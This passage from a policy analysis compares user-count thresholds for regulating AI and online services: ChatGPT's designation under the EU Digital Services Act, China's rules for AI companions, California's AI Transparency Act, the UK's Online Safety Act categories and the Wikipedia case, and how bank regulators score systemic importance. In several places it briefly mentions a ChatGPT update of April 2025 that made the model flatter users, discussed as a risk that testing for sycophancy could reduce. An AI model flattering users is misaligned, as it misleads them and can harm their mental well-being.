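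Where possible, companies should count a person only once, even if that person uses both a phone and a laptop. But the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) say that the DSA does not permit companies to track people to find duplicates. Companies may leave out bots they can identify.

Because the DSA counts the users of a whole service, OpenAI couldn't get below the threshold by dividing them among several versions of ChatGPT. But people who use another company's product built on an OpenAI model do not count as ChatGPT users.

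The Commission normally relies on the company's own user numbers, but it can use any other information it has, after giving the company ten working days to respond. A company that publishes nothing can therefore still be designated. This is an advantage over the AI Act, which does not require anyone to report user numbers.

### From 11 million to 186 million

OpenAI publishes an EU user count only for ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web. The latest count, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, or about two-fifths of the EU's population.

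| Six months to | Average monthly recipients in the EU | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 times |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 times |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 times |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 times |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 times |

OpenAI launched the search feature in October 2024, so the first average mostly covers the months before launch and is a poor baseline for measuring growth. The jump during 2025 is more informative because it shows how far a six-month average can lag behind current use of a fast-growing service.

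ChatGPT search's average number of users nearly tripled between March and September 2025. If the number of users grew at a constant rate, it grew by about 20% a month. The March average of 41.3 million would then mean roughly 43 million users in January 2025, 51 million in February and 62 million in March. ChatGPT search would have passed the 45 million threshold in February, eight months before OpenAI published an average above it. Growth was probably less steady than this, but ChatGPT search almost certainly had more than 45 million users in March, when its average was still 41.3 million.

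ChatGPT as a whole may have passed 45 million EU users even earlier. It had 500 million weekly users in March 2025, so if a tenth of them were in the EU, it had 50 million users there.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that every ChatGPT user should count. ChatGPT decides for itself when to search the web, so people may become search users without choosing to. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches for 46% of prompts. If searches were spread evenly, a person who sent five prompts in a month would have a 95% chance of setting off at least one:

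$$1 - 0.54^5 \approx 0.95$$

In practice, searches are not spread evenly across users, since some people use ChatGPT only for tasks such as editing emails. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the 159.1 million search users as "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU. OpenAI publishes no EU total that would confirm this. The total makes no difference to ChatGPT's designation, because search users alone are about four times the threshold, but it could matter for a smaller chatbot.

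### Fourteen months from the number to the duties

OpenAI published its first average monthly user count above the threshold on 22 October 2025, as Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported. In February 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the Commission aimed to finish its assessment in the first quarter of the year, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. The Commission finished the assessment five months later.

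| Date | Event | Time since OpenAI's first number above 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | ChatGPT search passes 45 million users (estimate) | 8 months before |
| 22 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes an average of 120.4 million | – |
| 31 March 2026 | The Commission's target for a decision passes | 5 months |
| 31 August 2026 | The Commission designates ChatGPT | 10 months |
| January 2027 | The extra duties begin | 14 months |

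On the day of the decision, MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) reported that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, but the Commission's announcement gives it four months, "i.e. by January 2027". January must be right, because Article 33 sets a period of four months from notification and the end of November is only three months after the decision.

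The Commission has moved much faster in other cases. It designated the online shop Shein two months after Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026, based on 51.7 million users of its broadcast channels in the first half of 2025, according to Telecomlive's *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content*. WhatsApp, like ChatGPT, combines functions that the DSA treats differently, which may be why both took longer than a marketplace like Shein.

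Regulators could have saved some time by asking for more frequent user numbers, which the recitals allow for fast-growing services. If growth was steady, the six-month average passed 45 million by the end of April 2025, so monthly reports would have shown this in May instead of October. The Commission could also have settled ChatGPT's legal category before it received the number, since the search feature was already public.

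In the meantime, the DSA's general rules for search engines applied to ChatGPT, and OpenAI had to publish transparency reports. But while ChatGPT's reported audience grew from 41 million to at least 159 million, the DSA did not require OpenAI to assess how the service might affect elections or users' mental health.

### Why a large number was not enough

The user threshold applies only to online platforms and online search engines. Both are "intermediary services", which broadly means that they carry, store or help people find information from others. A chatbot that fits neither category would not have the duties that the threshold triggers, even if it had 300 million users in the EU.

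Article 3 of the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format". The phrase "in any format" is the best argument for including ChatGPT, because a written summary is a format. When ChatGPT searches the web, it does the same job as Google or Bing, both of which now put AI summaries above their links. Lorente and Gardhouse add that it doesn't matter if some websites refuse to appear in ChatGPT's results, because Google also covers only part of the web. They also point to a recital of the AI Act that describes a chatbot searching the web as a possible search engine.

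Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the DSA's purpose. It argues that if the law exists to control the risks of services that guide millions of people to information, a service shouldn't be exempt because it writes a paragraph instead of listing links.

The legal scholar Joan Barata objected, in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, that only some of ChatGPT's features are search. He wanted to separate tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers, even if those answers began with a search. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University raised a related problem in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. The rules for intermediaries assume that a company is broadly neutral about content other people wrote, but ChatGPT writes its own answers.

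Barata's and Bassini's objections are much stronger for answers that ChatGPT gives from memory than for answers that summarise web pages and link to them. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that answers from memory should be included too, because a model's parameters store knowledge from the web in a way that works like a search engine's index. That stretches the definition of a search engine a long way. A person who has read many websites and answers from memory is not searching them, and the model can't provide a page written after its training ended.

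Another option was to classify ChatGPT as an online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. A platform stores information for its users and makes it available to the public. Ordinary prompts don't qualify because they stay private, but custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up and can share with everyone, probably do. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore wanted the Commission to treat ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform. But it is unknown how many people use custom GPTs, so the Commission would have had trouble showing that they alone reached 45 million users.

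Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label would have given OpenAI a legal advantage. Platforms generally aren't liable for what their users upload, and OpenAI could have claimed the same protection for ChatGPT's answers. However, the DSA leaves it unclear which liability rules apply to search engines. If they are hosting services, as Lorente and Gardhouse believe, they may have similar protection for other people's content. Under either label, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that ChatGPT's answers are other people's content.

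In its brief public reasoning, the Commission said ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". This reasoning is enough for a chatbot with built-in search, but it offers little basis for designating one without it, such as a companion chatbot that only converses. In 2025 the Commission concluded that the DSA's categories could cope with new technology, but said generative AI might require it to revisit that conclusion in a review due by 17 November 2027.

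OpenAI accepted the label for at least part of its product. It told the news site PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" and that it was preparing to comply (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*). The label may have some commercial value. According to Search Engine Journal, a July 2026 decision under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, allows chatbots to obtain Google's search data if they meet that law's definition of a search engine.

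### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

The Commission designated "ChatGPT", but OpenAI carefully refers to "ChatGPT search", and the difference could affect which answers the DSA covers. In an election example from Stan, who cites reporting by Politico, the DSA should cover ChatGPT's answer when someone asks it to name the candidates, but may not cover that person's later conversation with it about whom to vote for. If the estimate that ChatGPT searches for 46% of prompts is right, covering only search would exclude more than half of all prompts.

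According to MLex, a group of members of the European Parliament asked the Commission before the designation whether ChatGPT's search and conversation functions were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

Precedent gives some support to the narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service, and counted only the users of WhatsApp's channels. But private messages on Snapchat are separate from public posts, whereas in ChatGPT the same model writes answers with and without search, often in the same conversation. If an update makes the model flatter people, it will probably do so whether or not it has searched.

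Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the rules could cover chat without treating it as search. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function could be one of these. The Commission's announcement also mentions powers to investigate "any related system", though only "where applicable". OpenAI could reply that a related system must contribute to search in some way, and that a conversation about loneliness does not.

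The Zalando case is of limited help in deciding which ChatGPT users to count. Zalando is an online shop that sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers. The EU's General Court upheld its designation as a very large platform in September 2025, and the Commission cites it as an example of a hybrid service. Under the Commission's guidance, such shops must count every visitor because anyone who comes for the shop's own goods will see the other sellers' goods on the same pages. That reasoning does not apply to a ChatGPT user who asks for a birthday poem, because that user sees no web pages.

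The broader reading makes more sense for risk assessment, because OpenAI can't usefully assess the model's behaviour in only part of a conversation. A court might still prefer the narrower reading, since the DSA regulates intermediaries and a chatbot that answers without searching the web is hardly an intermediary. The choice between them matters most for emotional conversations, which rarely need a web search and include some of the most worrying cases in OpenAI's own estimates.

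### What the duties could reveal or reduce

"Systemic risk" has a much broader meaning in the DSA than in the AI Act. OpenAI must assess four categories of risk: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on elections, public debate and public security; and effects on public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The biased homework helper imagined earlier would clearly raise a question of discrimination, but its 30 million users would be too few for these duties to apply.

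The table compares the main duties with the three kinds of harm that grow with use.

| Duty | Many small harms to users | Dependence on the provider | Change across society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks every year, and before launching critical features | Yes, including harm to mental health | Not among the four categories | Partly, such as effects on elections and news media |
| Reduce those risks | Yes, through testing and design | No | Only as far as one company's design can |
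| Pay for an independent audit | Checks whether OpenAI did its duty | No | Checks whether OpenAI did its duty |
| Give researchers data | Yes, if the data are detailed enough | Possibly, by studying outages | Yes, over several years |
| Publish a register of advertisements | Misleading advertisements | No | Paid influence on public opinion |

The DSA could help most with harm to individual users. Suppose that, after the duties had begun, OpenAI released another flattering update like the one of April 2025. The law requires a company to assess a feature before launch if it is "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks, but OpenAI regarded the April update as routine, so it might not assess a similar one. The yearly assessment would be more useful, because it should identify flattery as a risk to mental well-being. OpenAI would then need a reasonable way to reduce that risk, such as testing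 every update for sycophancy, and an auditor could check that the test existed and was used. On the narrow reading, though, OpenAI might claim that the test had to cover only answers based on a web search.

The DSA covers dependence much less well. If ChatGPT were unavailable for a week, millions of people might struggle with their work, but none of the four categories covers the loss of a service. The DSA is even less relevant to hospitals and firms that build on OpenAI's models through its API, since their software isn't ChatGPT. Under the recitals, companies should consider whether a harm is irreversible and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation, which are good questions to ask about lost skills. A study of whether teenagers who use ChatGPT become worse at writing might fit under the protection of minors' mental development, but a study of whether doctors become worse at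 finding growths would be harder to fit into any category.

The Act explicitly covers some changes across society, including damage to media pluralism, the variety of independent news sources. If people read ChatGPT's summary instead of visiting a newspaper's site, the newspaper loses income and may publish less. That would affect its remaining readers, including those who never use a chatbot.

Lorente and Gardhouse cite data showing that ChatGPT sent people to news websites 25 million times between January and May 2025, compared with 1 million a year earlier. But Verfassungsblog cites research in which people using chatbots clicked through to websites 95.7% less often than people using ordinary search. Chatbots can therefore send more visitors to news sites every year and still reduce their total traffic, if they replace searches that would have sent more. To measure the net effect, researchers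 would need to know how many ChatGPT users would otherwise have used a search engine.

OpenAI could reduce this harm, for example by making its links more prominent, but it has little reason to publish evidence that its product weakens newspapers. Access for outside researchers is therefore especially valuable. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using this right to examine whether Google's AI summaries take visitors from news sites.

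Researchers also have a right to use publicly accessible data, but it will help them less with ChatGPT than with a social network such as Reddit, because almost all of ChatGPT's answers are private. To study bias or flattery in real use, researchers would need information from conversations that may mention illnesses, marriages and crimes. OpenAI could provide totals instead, such as how often ChatGPT agreed with a false statement, but researchers would then depend on OpenAI's method of counting.

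The right to data also does not include a right to run experiments. OpenAI's records do not show how well a person writes or reasons without ChatGPT. An outage might serve as a rough substitute for a test in which people stop using it. If researchers had hourly usage by region, they could check whether, for instance, pupils in places with heavy use handed in worse work on days when ChatGPT was down. Such a comparison would measure reliance on ChatGPT, but not loss of skill.

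OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. The advertising register will have to show each advertisement, who paid for it and how they targeted it. This should make paid political messages easier to find, but it won't reveal bias in the model's ordinary answers.

OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment when its duties begin in January 2027, but doesn't have to publish it until after the first audit. Auditors must give a positive or negative opinion and list anything they couldn't examine. They assess whether the company complied with the law, not whether its users are better off.

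The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. According to Verfassungsblog, investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, so a fine for an offence in January 2027 might not arrive until 2028 or 2029. Fines are too slow to stop an episode like the flattering update, which lasted five days, but they give a company a reason to have the right tests in place beforehand.

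The duties are also expensive. Verfassungsblog cites estimates of between $150 million and €260 million a year for one large platform. At the higher estimate, ChatGPT would pay about €1.40 for each of its 185.6 million search users in the EU, while a service that had just reached the 45 million threshold would pay almost €6 per user. A simpler service would probably pay less, but if the threshold were much lower, small companies could struggle to afford the same duties.

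## User-count rules in China, California and the United Kingdom

China, California and the United Kingdom each have a rule that combines a user threshold with a type of service. China's covers AI that imitates a human companion, California's covers AI that generates media, and the UK's covers services that recommend or forward what their users post. Only the Chinese rule deals directly with people becoming dependent on AI. Its main duties apply from the first user, so the threshold adds little to them.

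| | China | California | UK (Category 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of service | Continuing emotional interaction with a human-like AI | Generative AI open to the public in the state | Users see one another's posts, and algorithms affect which ones |
| Number of users | 1 million registered, or 100,000 active in a month | More than 1 million visitors or users a month | More than 34 million a month, or 7 million if users can also forward posts |
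| Lowest number as a share of the population | 0.007% | 2.6%, if all are Californians | 10% |
| What crossing it adds | Another safety assessment | Labels for AI-made media and a free detection tool | Optional identity checks, content filters, transparency reports and more |
| Start | 15 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Expected in 2027 |

### AI companions in China

Five Chinese agencies, including the country's internet regulator, issued measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services in April 2026. They took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Article 2 covers services that use AI to imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa,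 *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Singer and Sheehan (2026), who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, saw the December 2025 draft as a significant expansion of China's AI rules, from controlling content to preventing addiction and psychological harm.

A provider must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The draft rules had the same thresholds. A major technical change also requires an assessment, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026). Services will usually reach the monthly threshold first, because they reach the registration threshold first only if fewer than one in ten registered users are active in a given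 month.

This sequence answers much of the objection that user-count rules take effect too late. The first assessment happens before the service can harm anyone, and the second can draw on real conversations, which don't exist at launch. However, there is no higher threshold, so growing from 1 million to 50 million users would not by itself trigger another assessment if the service's features and technology stayed the same.

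The other duties don't depend on the number of users. Han Kun describes a special mode with time limits for minors, a ban on offering them virtual partners or relatives, and a requirement for guardians' consent before children under 14 use other human-like services. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If a user clearly faces a serious financial loss or a danger to life or health, the provider must take further steps and, where necessary, contact a guardian or emergency contact.

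The December draft, in the text carried by the news site Huanqiu, would have required providers to remind users who showed signs of over-reliance or addiction that they were talking to AI, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It would also have barred companion services from obstructing users who wanted to leave. Another article would have required providers to handle feature shutdowns and outages properly, for example by giving advance notice, which would let attached users prepare but wouldn't provide a substitute.

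None of the duties that Han Kun describes requires a provider to measure reliance by finding out how users cope without the service. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the legal scholars Dong and Wang also criticise the adopted measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose adding mental state. That would cover a depressed 35-year-old, whom rules for minors and older people do not cover, but providers would need very private information about their users to apply it.

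A company would gain little by staying below the user threshold. It could divide 900,000 active users equally among ten apps to keep each below 100,000, but it would then need ten launch assessments, whereas a single app would need only one at launch and one at the threshold. Redesigning the product to fall outside the definition is a more promising way to avoid the rules. In its comment on the draft, Han Kun (2025) noted that the term "emotional interaction" was open to dispute, for instance over whether it covered a chatbot that only explains science. Dong and Wang think the adopted definitions still need improvement.

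### China's older test has no number

Since 2018, China has also required safety assessments from online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". These services, such as forums and live streams, let people express opinions publicly or organise collective action. Later rules on synthetic media and generative AI use the same test. Services must also do an assessment when a large increase in users significantly changes their influence, but the 2018 rules set no threshold for the increase.

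A company can't avoid a test like this by stopping at 99,999 users, and a forum with 5,000 members may qualify if its members are organising a strike. But companies can't be sure when the test applies, which gives officials a lot of discretion. The test is also a poor guide to dependence because it concerns influence over public events. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night may be very dependent on it without expressing any opinion in public. The 2026 measures cover that person directly, and their fixed numbers are much easier to apply.

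### California counts visitors and labels media

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), also known as SB 942, applies to any "covered provider", meaning anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than 1 million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in the state. The law was due to start in January 2026, but an amendment, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026. It is now in operation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026).

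A covered provider must put a hidden, machine-readable label in the images, video and audio that its system generates, and let users add a visible one. It must also offer a free tool that checks whether its system made or altered a piece of media. According to LexBlog, the law is mainly about detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings.

The number of users is only a rough guide to how much synthetic media a system puts into circulation. If 50,000 people each make 1,000 clips a month with a video generator, they produce 50 million clips, yet the company is far below the threshold. A generator with 5 million users who each make one clip a month produces a tenth as many, but the law covers it. A count of files generated would suit this law better, and a provider could get it from its own servers.

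The definition doesn't say whether the million visitors must be in California, so a system with 1.1 million visitors worldwide and 20,000 in the state might qualify. It also gives no averaging period, so one unusually busy month might be enough. If a developer supplies the same model to 50 apps with 100,000 users each, it is unclear whether the developer has one system with 5 million users or no system of its own. A firm that wanted to avoid the duties could use this ambiguity by supplying its model through smaller apps, or it could block access from California.

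From 1 January 2027, AB 853 adds a second user threshold for large platforms that spread synthetic media. The first covers companies that make it. The new threshold applies to social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging and stand-alone search services that have had more than 2 million unique monthly users and distribute content to people who did not create it, according to Orrick (2025). Further duties follow in 2028, according to National Law Review.

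These duties concern disclosure and do not address dependence. The *California AI Transparency Act* (California Legislature, 2025) requires the detection tool only for image, video and audio content, so a chatbot could flatter users in text without affecting its compliance. California has a separate law on companion chatbots, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) discusses alongside AB 853.

### How the UK arrived at 7 million and 34 million

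The UK's Online Safety Act is more explicit about why it considers size and function together. All services covered by the Act have duties about illegal content and protecting children. The largest have extra duties, and those in Category 1 have the most. Before ministers set the conditions for that category, the Act required Ofcom, the communications regulator, to study how "easily, quickly and widely" users' content spreads.

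Ofcom found little existing research on what makes content spread (*Categorisation*, 2024). Based on its own analysis, it chose the two features that seemed to contribute most: algorithms that recommend content, and buttons for forwarding it to other users. It rejected a test of function alone because a small service can't spread content as widely. It also rejected a test of size alone because some very large services mainly carry messages between people who already know each other. The government accepted Ofcom's advice to cover services with more than 34 million UK users and a recommendation system, or more than 7 million if users could also forward content.

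There was little evidence for the functions and even less for the exact user numbers. Ofcom's chief executive told the minister that no available research showed a number of users at which content began to spread markedly faster or further (Dawes, 2024). Ofcom used its judgement after estimating how many services different thresholds would cover if those services had both features.

| Threshold (UK users) | Services covered | Compared with 7 million |
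|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 25 | 9 more |
| 3 million | 22 | 6 more |
| 4 million | 18 | 2 more |
| 5, 6 or 7 million | 16 | No change |

A practical argument for 7 million is that the table shows the same number of services covered between 5 and 7 million, so a moderate error in counting users would probably not change which services have to comply. But this doesn't measure how much harm the services do. The Chinese and Californian thresholds are round numbers, which suggests that judgement played a large part there too.

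The UK thresholds also leave out small services that may be dangerous. In 2024, the minister then in charge worried that the rules would cover Amazon but not Pornhub, and her successor acknowledged concerns about "small but risky" services in a statement published by Parallel Parliament (2024). Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) explain that Ofcom can't put a service with too few users in a category, however risky the service is, though Ofcom can still enforce the general duties.

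In July 2026, Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* listed 11 services in Category 1, including TikTok, YouTube and Roblox. It put ChatGPT's search feature in Category 2A, which covers search engines with more than 7 million UK users. Unlike the European Commission, Ofcom directly addressed the boundary between search and chat. The extra duties apply to search, and the listing does not mean they apply to the rest of the chatbot.

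Ofcom also keeps a list of "emerging" Category 1 services, which includes those with the relevant functions and three-quarters of the required number of users. These services have no extra duties, but the list gives Ofcom some warning. A service that grows by 2% a month takes more than a year to go from 5.25 million users to 7 million, while one that grows by 20% a month takes about seven weeks.

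### Wikipedia's challenge

Wikipedia is a test case for whether size and function together are enough to identify risk. About 26 million people in the UK use it each month. Most come to look something up, and few see its New Pages Feed, a tool that sorts new articles so that volunteers can check them. Read literally, the UK regulations might still count the feed as a recommendation system, because they define one as a system whose algorithms affect how users may encounter other users' content. If the feed did qualify and Wikipedia also had a forwarding function, Wikipedia would be in Category 1.

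The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, and a volunteer editor took the government to court. *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), Mr Justice Johnson's judgment, explains why Wikipedia would find the Category 1 duties hard to meet. A Category 1 service must let adults filter out content from people who haven't verified their identity. A social network can do this by hiding some posts, but a single Wikipedia article can combine the work of thousands of people, and removing the unverified edits would leave text that made no sense. To avoid Category 1 status, Wikipedia might have to shut out about three-quarters of its UK readers or disable useful functions.

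No one challenged the foundation's evidence that the risk was low. In 2024, it received 664 requests to remove material from its projects and had to comply with four. TikTok received 375,899 reports of illegal content and removed 63,723 items. The two sets of figures aren't quite comparable, but TikTok's are far larger.

Wikimedia also argued that a user count should reflect the time people spend on a site. People spend about 18 minutes a month on Wikipedia, compared with 32 hours on the sites of Meta or Alphabet. At those rates, Wikipedia's 26 million users spend about 7.8 million hours a month there, while a social network with 7 million users would have 224 million hours of use. Wikipedia would have almost four times as many users as the social network, but the network would have about 29 times as many hours of use.

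Johnson dismissed the challenge in August 2025. He accepted that the criteria might cover services where content does not really go viral, but said the law did not require them to be perfect and nobody had proposed a worked-out alternative. Officials had known that Wikipedia was an "outlier". They had considered exempting charities or services without advertising, and counting only recommendation systems that were "integral" to a service, but feared creating loopholes. The argument about time did not persuade Johnson because he saw no clear evidence linking time spent to the spread of content, and officials had found that a similar measure would be very difficult to apply.

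That reasoning is fair for a rule about spread, but it would be weaker for a rule about dependence, where time spent is much more closely tied to the harm.

Johnson also agreed with Wikimedia that fixed rules are more usual where officials must make a very large number of decisions. The evidence here suggested that fewer than 20 services were involved. Parliament could have let Ofcom judge each one, but it had chosen not to. With so few services, a second look at each would have taken little work. Spain's October 2023 paper on the AI Act had proposed a similar step, which would let a provider above the user threshold show that its product lacked the expected risks.

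The court warned that if the duties significantly impeded Wikipedia's operations, the government would have to justify that as a proportionate limit on free expression, and might have to change the regulations or exempt services like Wikipedia. In July 2026, Ofcom told the foundation that Wikipedia was not currently in Category 1. *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act* (Bradley-Schmieg, 2026), written by one of the foundation's lawyers, says Ofcom relied on "a novel reading of the law".

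Wikipedia is still on the emerging list because, by its own estimate, it has 26 million users, 2% above the cut-off of 25.5 million. Its size alone can't bring it into Category 1, but since it is far above 7 million users, a finding that it had both functions would do so immediately. The foundation avoided the extra duties through legal interpretation, and the criteria never took account of how little harm Wikipedia does.

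Other companies could avoid Category 1 in a more useful way than turning away readers to stay below 7 million, which would make nobody safer. A social network with 20 million UK users could remove its forwarding button, which would raise the applicable threshold from 7 million to 34 million. If Ofcom is right about forwarding, this would also slow the spread of harmful posts.

The Category 1 duties mostly concern content, identity and transparency. They include protecting journalism, preventing fraudulent advertising and applying a service's own terms consistently, and many were still in draft in July 2026, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026). They don't require a service to find out whether people can manage without it.

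### One companion app under three rules

Suppose a company runs an app in which people talk to AI companions and receive pictures and voice messages from them. Users can publish companions they have designed, an algorithm recommends popular ones, and other users can forward them to friends. The app has 2 million monthly users, who are all in China in the first case, all in California in the second, and all in the UK in the third.

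| Users' location | Result of the user count | Main duties under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20 times the monthly threshold | A second safety assessment, on top of the duties to protect minors and respond to users in distress |
| California | Twice the threshold for AI providers | Labels for pictures and voice messages, and a detection tool |
| UK | Below 7 million, and below the 5.25 million for the emerging list | No Category 1 duties |

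In China, the second assessment would have come when the app reached 100,000 users, 5% of its present number. In California, the separate threshold for large platforms requires more than 2 million users, so it would not yet apply in 2027. One more user could bring the app under that threshold if the sharing feature made the app a social media service. In the UK, the app has both functions that Ofcom considers important and would enter Category 1 if it passed 7 million users. Until then, the general duties on illegal content and child safety would still apply to the companions that users publish.

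Suppose that 1% of the users, or 20,000 people, talk to their companion for four hours every night and become distressed when they can't. The Chinese measures would require the company to respond to extreme distress that appears in their conversations. California's transparency law would require it to label the pictures they receive. The UK's Category 1 duties would not apply. Even if the service had 7 million users, those duties would mainly cover the companions that people share, because no other user sees the private conversations.

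The company could also change the app to avoid each rule. If it stopped generating pictures and voice messages, California's labelling duties would no longer apply. If it removed the recommendations, the app could not enter Category 1, however many people used it. In both cases, the 20,000 people could keep using the app as before. To avoid the Chinese measures, the company would have to stop offering continuing emotional interaction, which is probably what made those people dependent.

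## How bank and cloud regulators score dependence

Financial regulators have come closer to measuring how badly users would cope if a service disappeared, which a count of users does not measure. They score the world's largest banks by the damage each one's failure would do, and they have begun to list the technology companies that many banks and insurers could not easily replace. A bank's score determines how much extra capital it needs, and listed technology companies come under direct supervision.

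### Scoring banks by the damage their failure would do

During the financial crisis of 2007–09, governments rescued several large banks because they feared what a collapse would do to everyone else. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, later devised a way to identify such banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, publishes a list of them each year. A listed bank must have extra capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses.

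"Systemic risk" in bank regulation means risk to the financial system as a whole. The method in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* measures how much a bank's failure would hurt that system and the wider economy. It leaves out how likely the bank is to fail, so two banks that do the same business get the same score even if one is run more cautiously.

The score has five categories, each worth 20%: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. They contain 13 indicators, such as the payments a bank processes and the money it owes to other financial firms. For each indicator, the bank's score is its share of the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks:

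$$\text{Indicator score} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{\text{Bank's amount}}{\text{Total for all banks in the sample}}$$

Scores are in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent, so a bank with 3% of all payments scores 300 for payments. Each category score is an average of its indicators, most of which count equally, and the overall score is the average of the five categories. In substitutability, though, payments and the assets a bank looks after for clients count for a third each, while trading and underwriting (selling new shares and bonds for companies) count for a sixth each.

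An invented bank, Northbank, shows how this works.

| Category | Northbank's share of the total for each indicator | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.0% of loans, investments and other exposures | 200 |
| Interconnectedness | 2.4% of claims on other financial firms, 1.6% of debts to them, 1.4% of securities issued | 180 |
| Substitutability | 20% of assets held for clients, 9% of payments, 1% of underwriting, 2% of trading | 1,017, capped at 500 |
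| Complexity | 3.0% of privately traded derivatives, 0.9% of assets that are hard to value, 1.2% of securities held for trading or sale | 170 |
| Cross-border activity | 1.1% of claims on other countries, 1.2% of debts to them | 115 |

$$\frac{200 + 180 + 500 + 170 + 115}{5} = 233$$

A bank joins the list if its score reaches 130, which corresponds to an average share of 1.3%. Above that, the Committee sorts banks into "buckets" 100 points wide. The extra capital is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments adjusted for risk. The bank counts below are from the November 2026 list, as reported in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

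| Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530 or more | 3.5% | None |

Northbank would be in the second bucket and need an extra 1.5%. The buckets let the duty grow or shrink with the bank's importance, whereas a user threshold, such as the 45 million in the Digital Services Act, imposes all its duties at once. In 2026, the extra requirement rose to 2% for the French bank BNP Paribas and fell to 1% for Japan's MUFG (Walker, 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*).

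Regulators can override a score, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose a lower requirement than a higher one, presumably because it may be tempted to favour its own banks. The Committee asks other countries' supervisors for more evidence when they want a higher requirement. The UK rules that Wikipedia challenged allow no such adjustment.

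### How close the score comes to dependence

Substitutability is the most relevant of the five categories to AI providers, but none of its indicators measures how long customers would take to switch. The Committee infers switching time from market share, reasoning that other banks would struggle to take over a large bank's work quickly. That is plausible, but two banks that each look after 20% of all client assets would get the same score for those assets even if one bank's clients could leave in a week and the other's needed a year.

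In 2013 the Committee also capped the substitutability category at 500, because it found that the category was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or looking after assets by more than it had intended. Without the cap, Northbank would score 336 and need 2% in extra capital. The cap therefore helps the banks whose customers might have the most trouble finding an alternative. In the current rules, the Committee says it wants to find another method so that it can remove the cap.

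Shares also have the drawback of showing how business is divided among banks but not how much there is. If every bank doubled in size, all the scores would stay the same, although any one failure could do far more damage. (Regulators have a separate capital buffer for growth in lending across the economy.) An AI provider's share would be misleading in the same way. If every hospital went from using AI for letters to using it for diagnosis, and none changed provider, each provider's share of hospitals would stay the same, but an outage would be much more dangerous.

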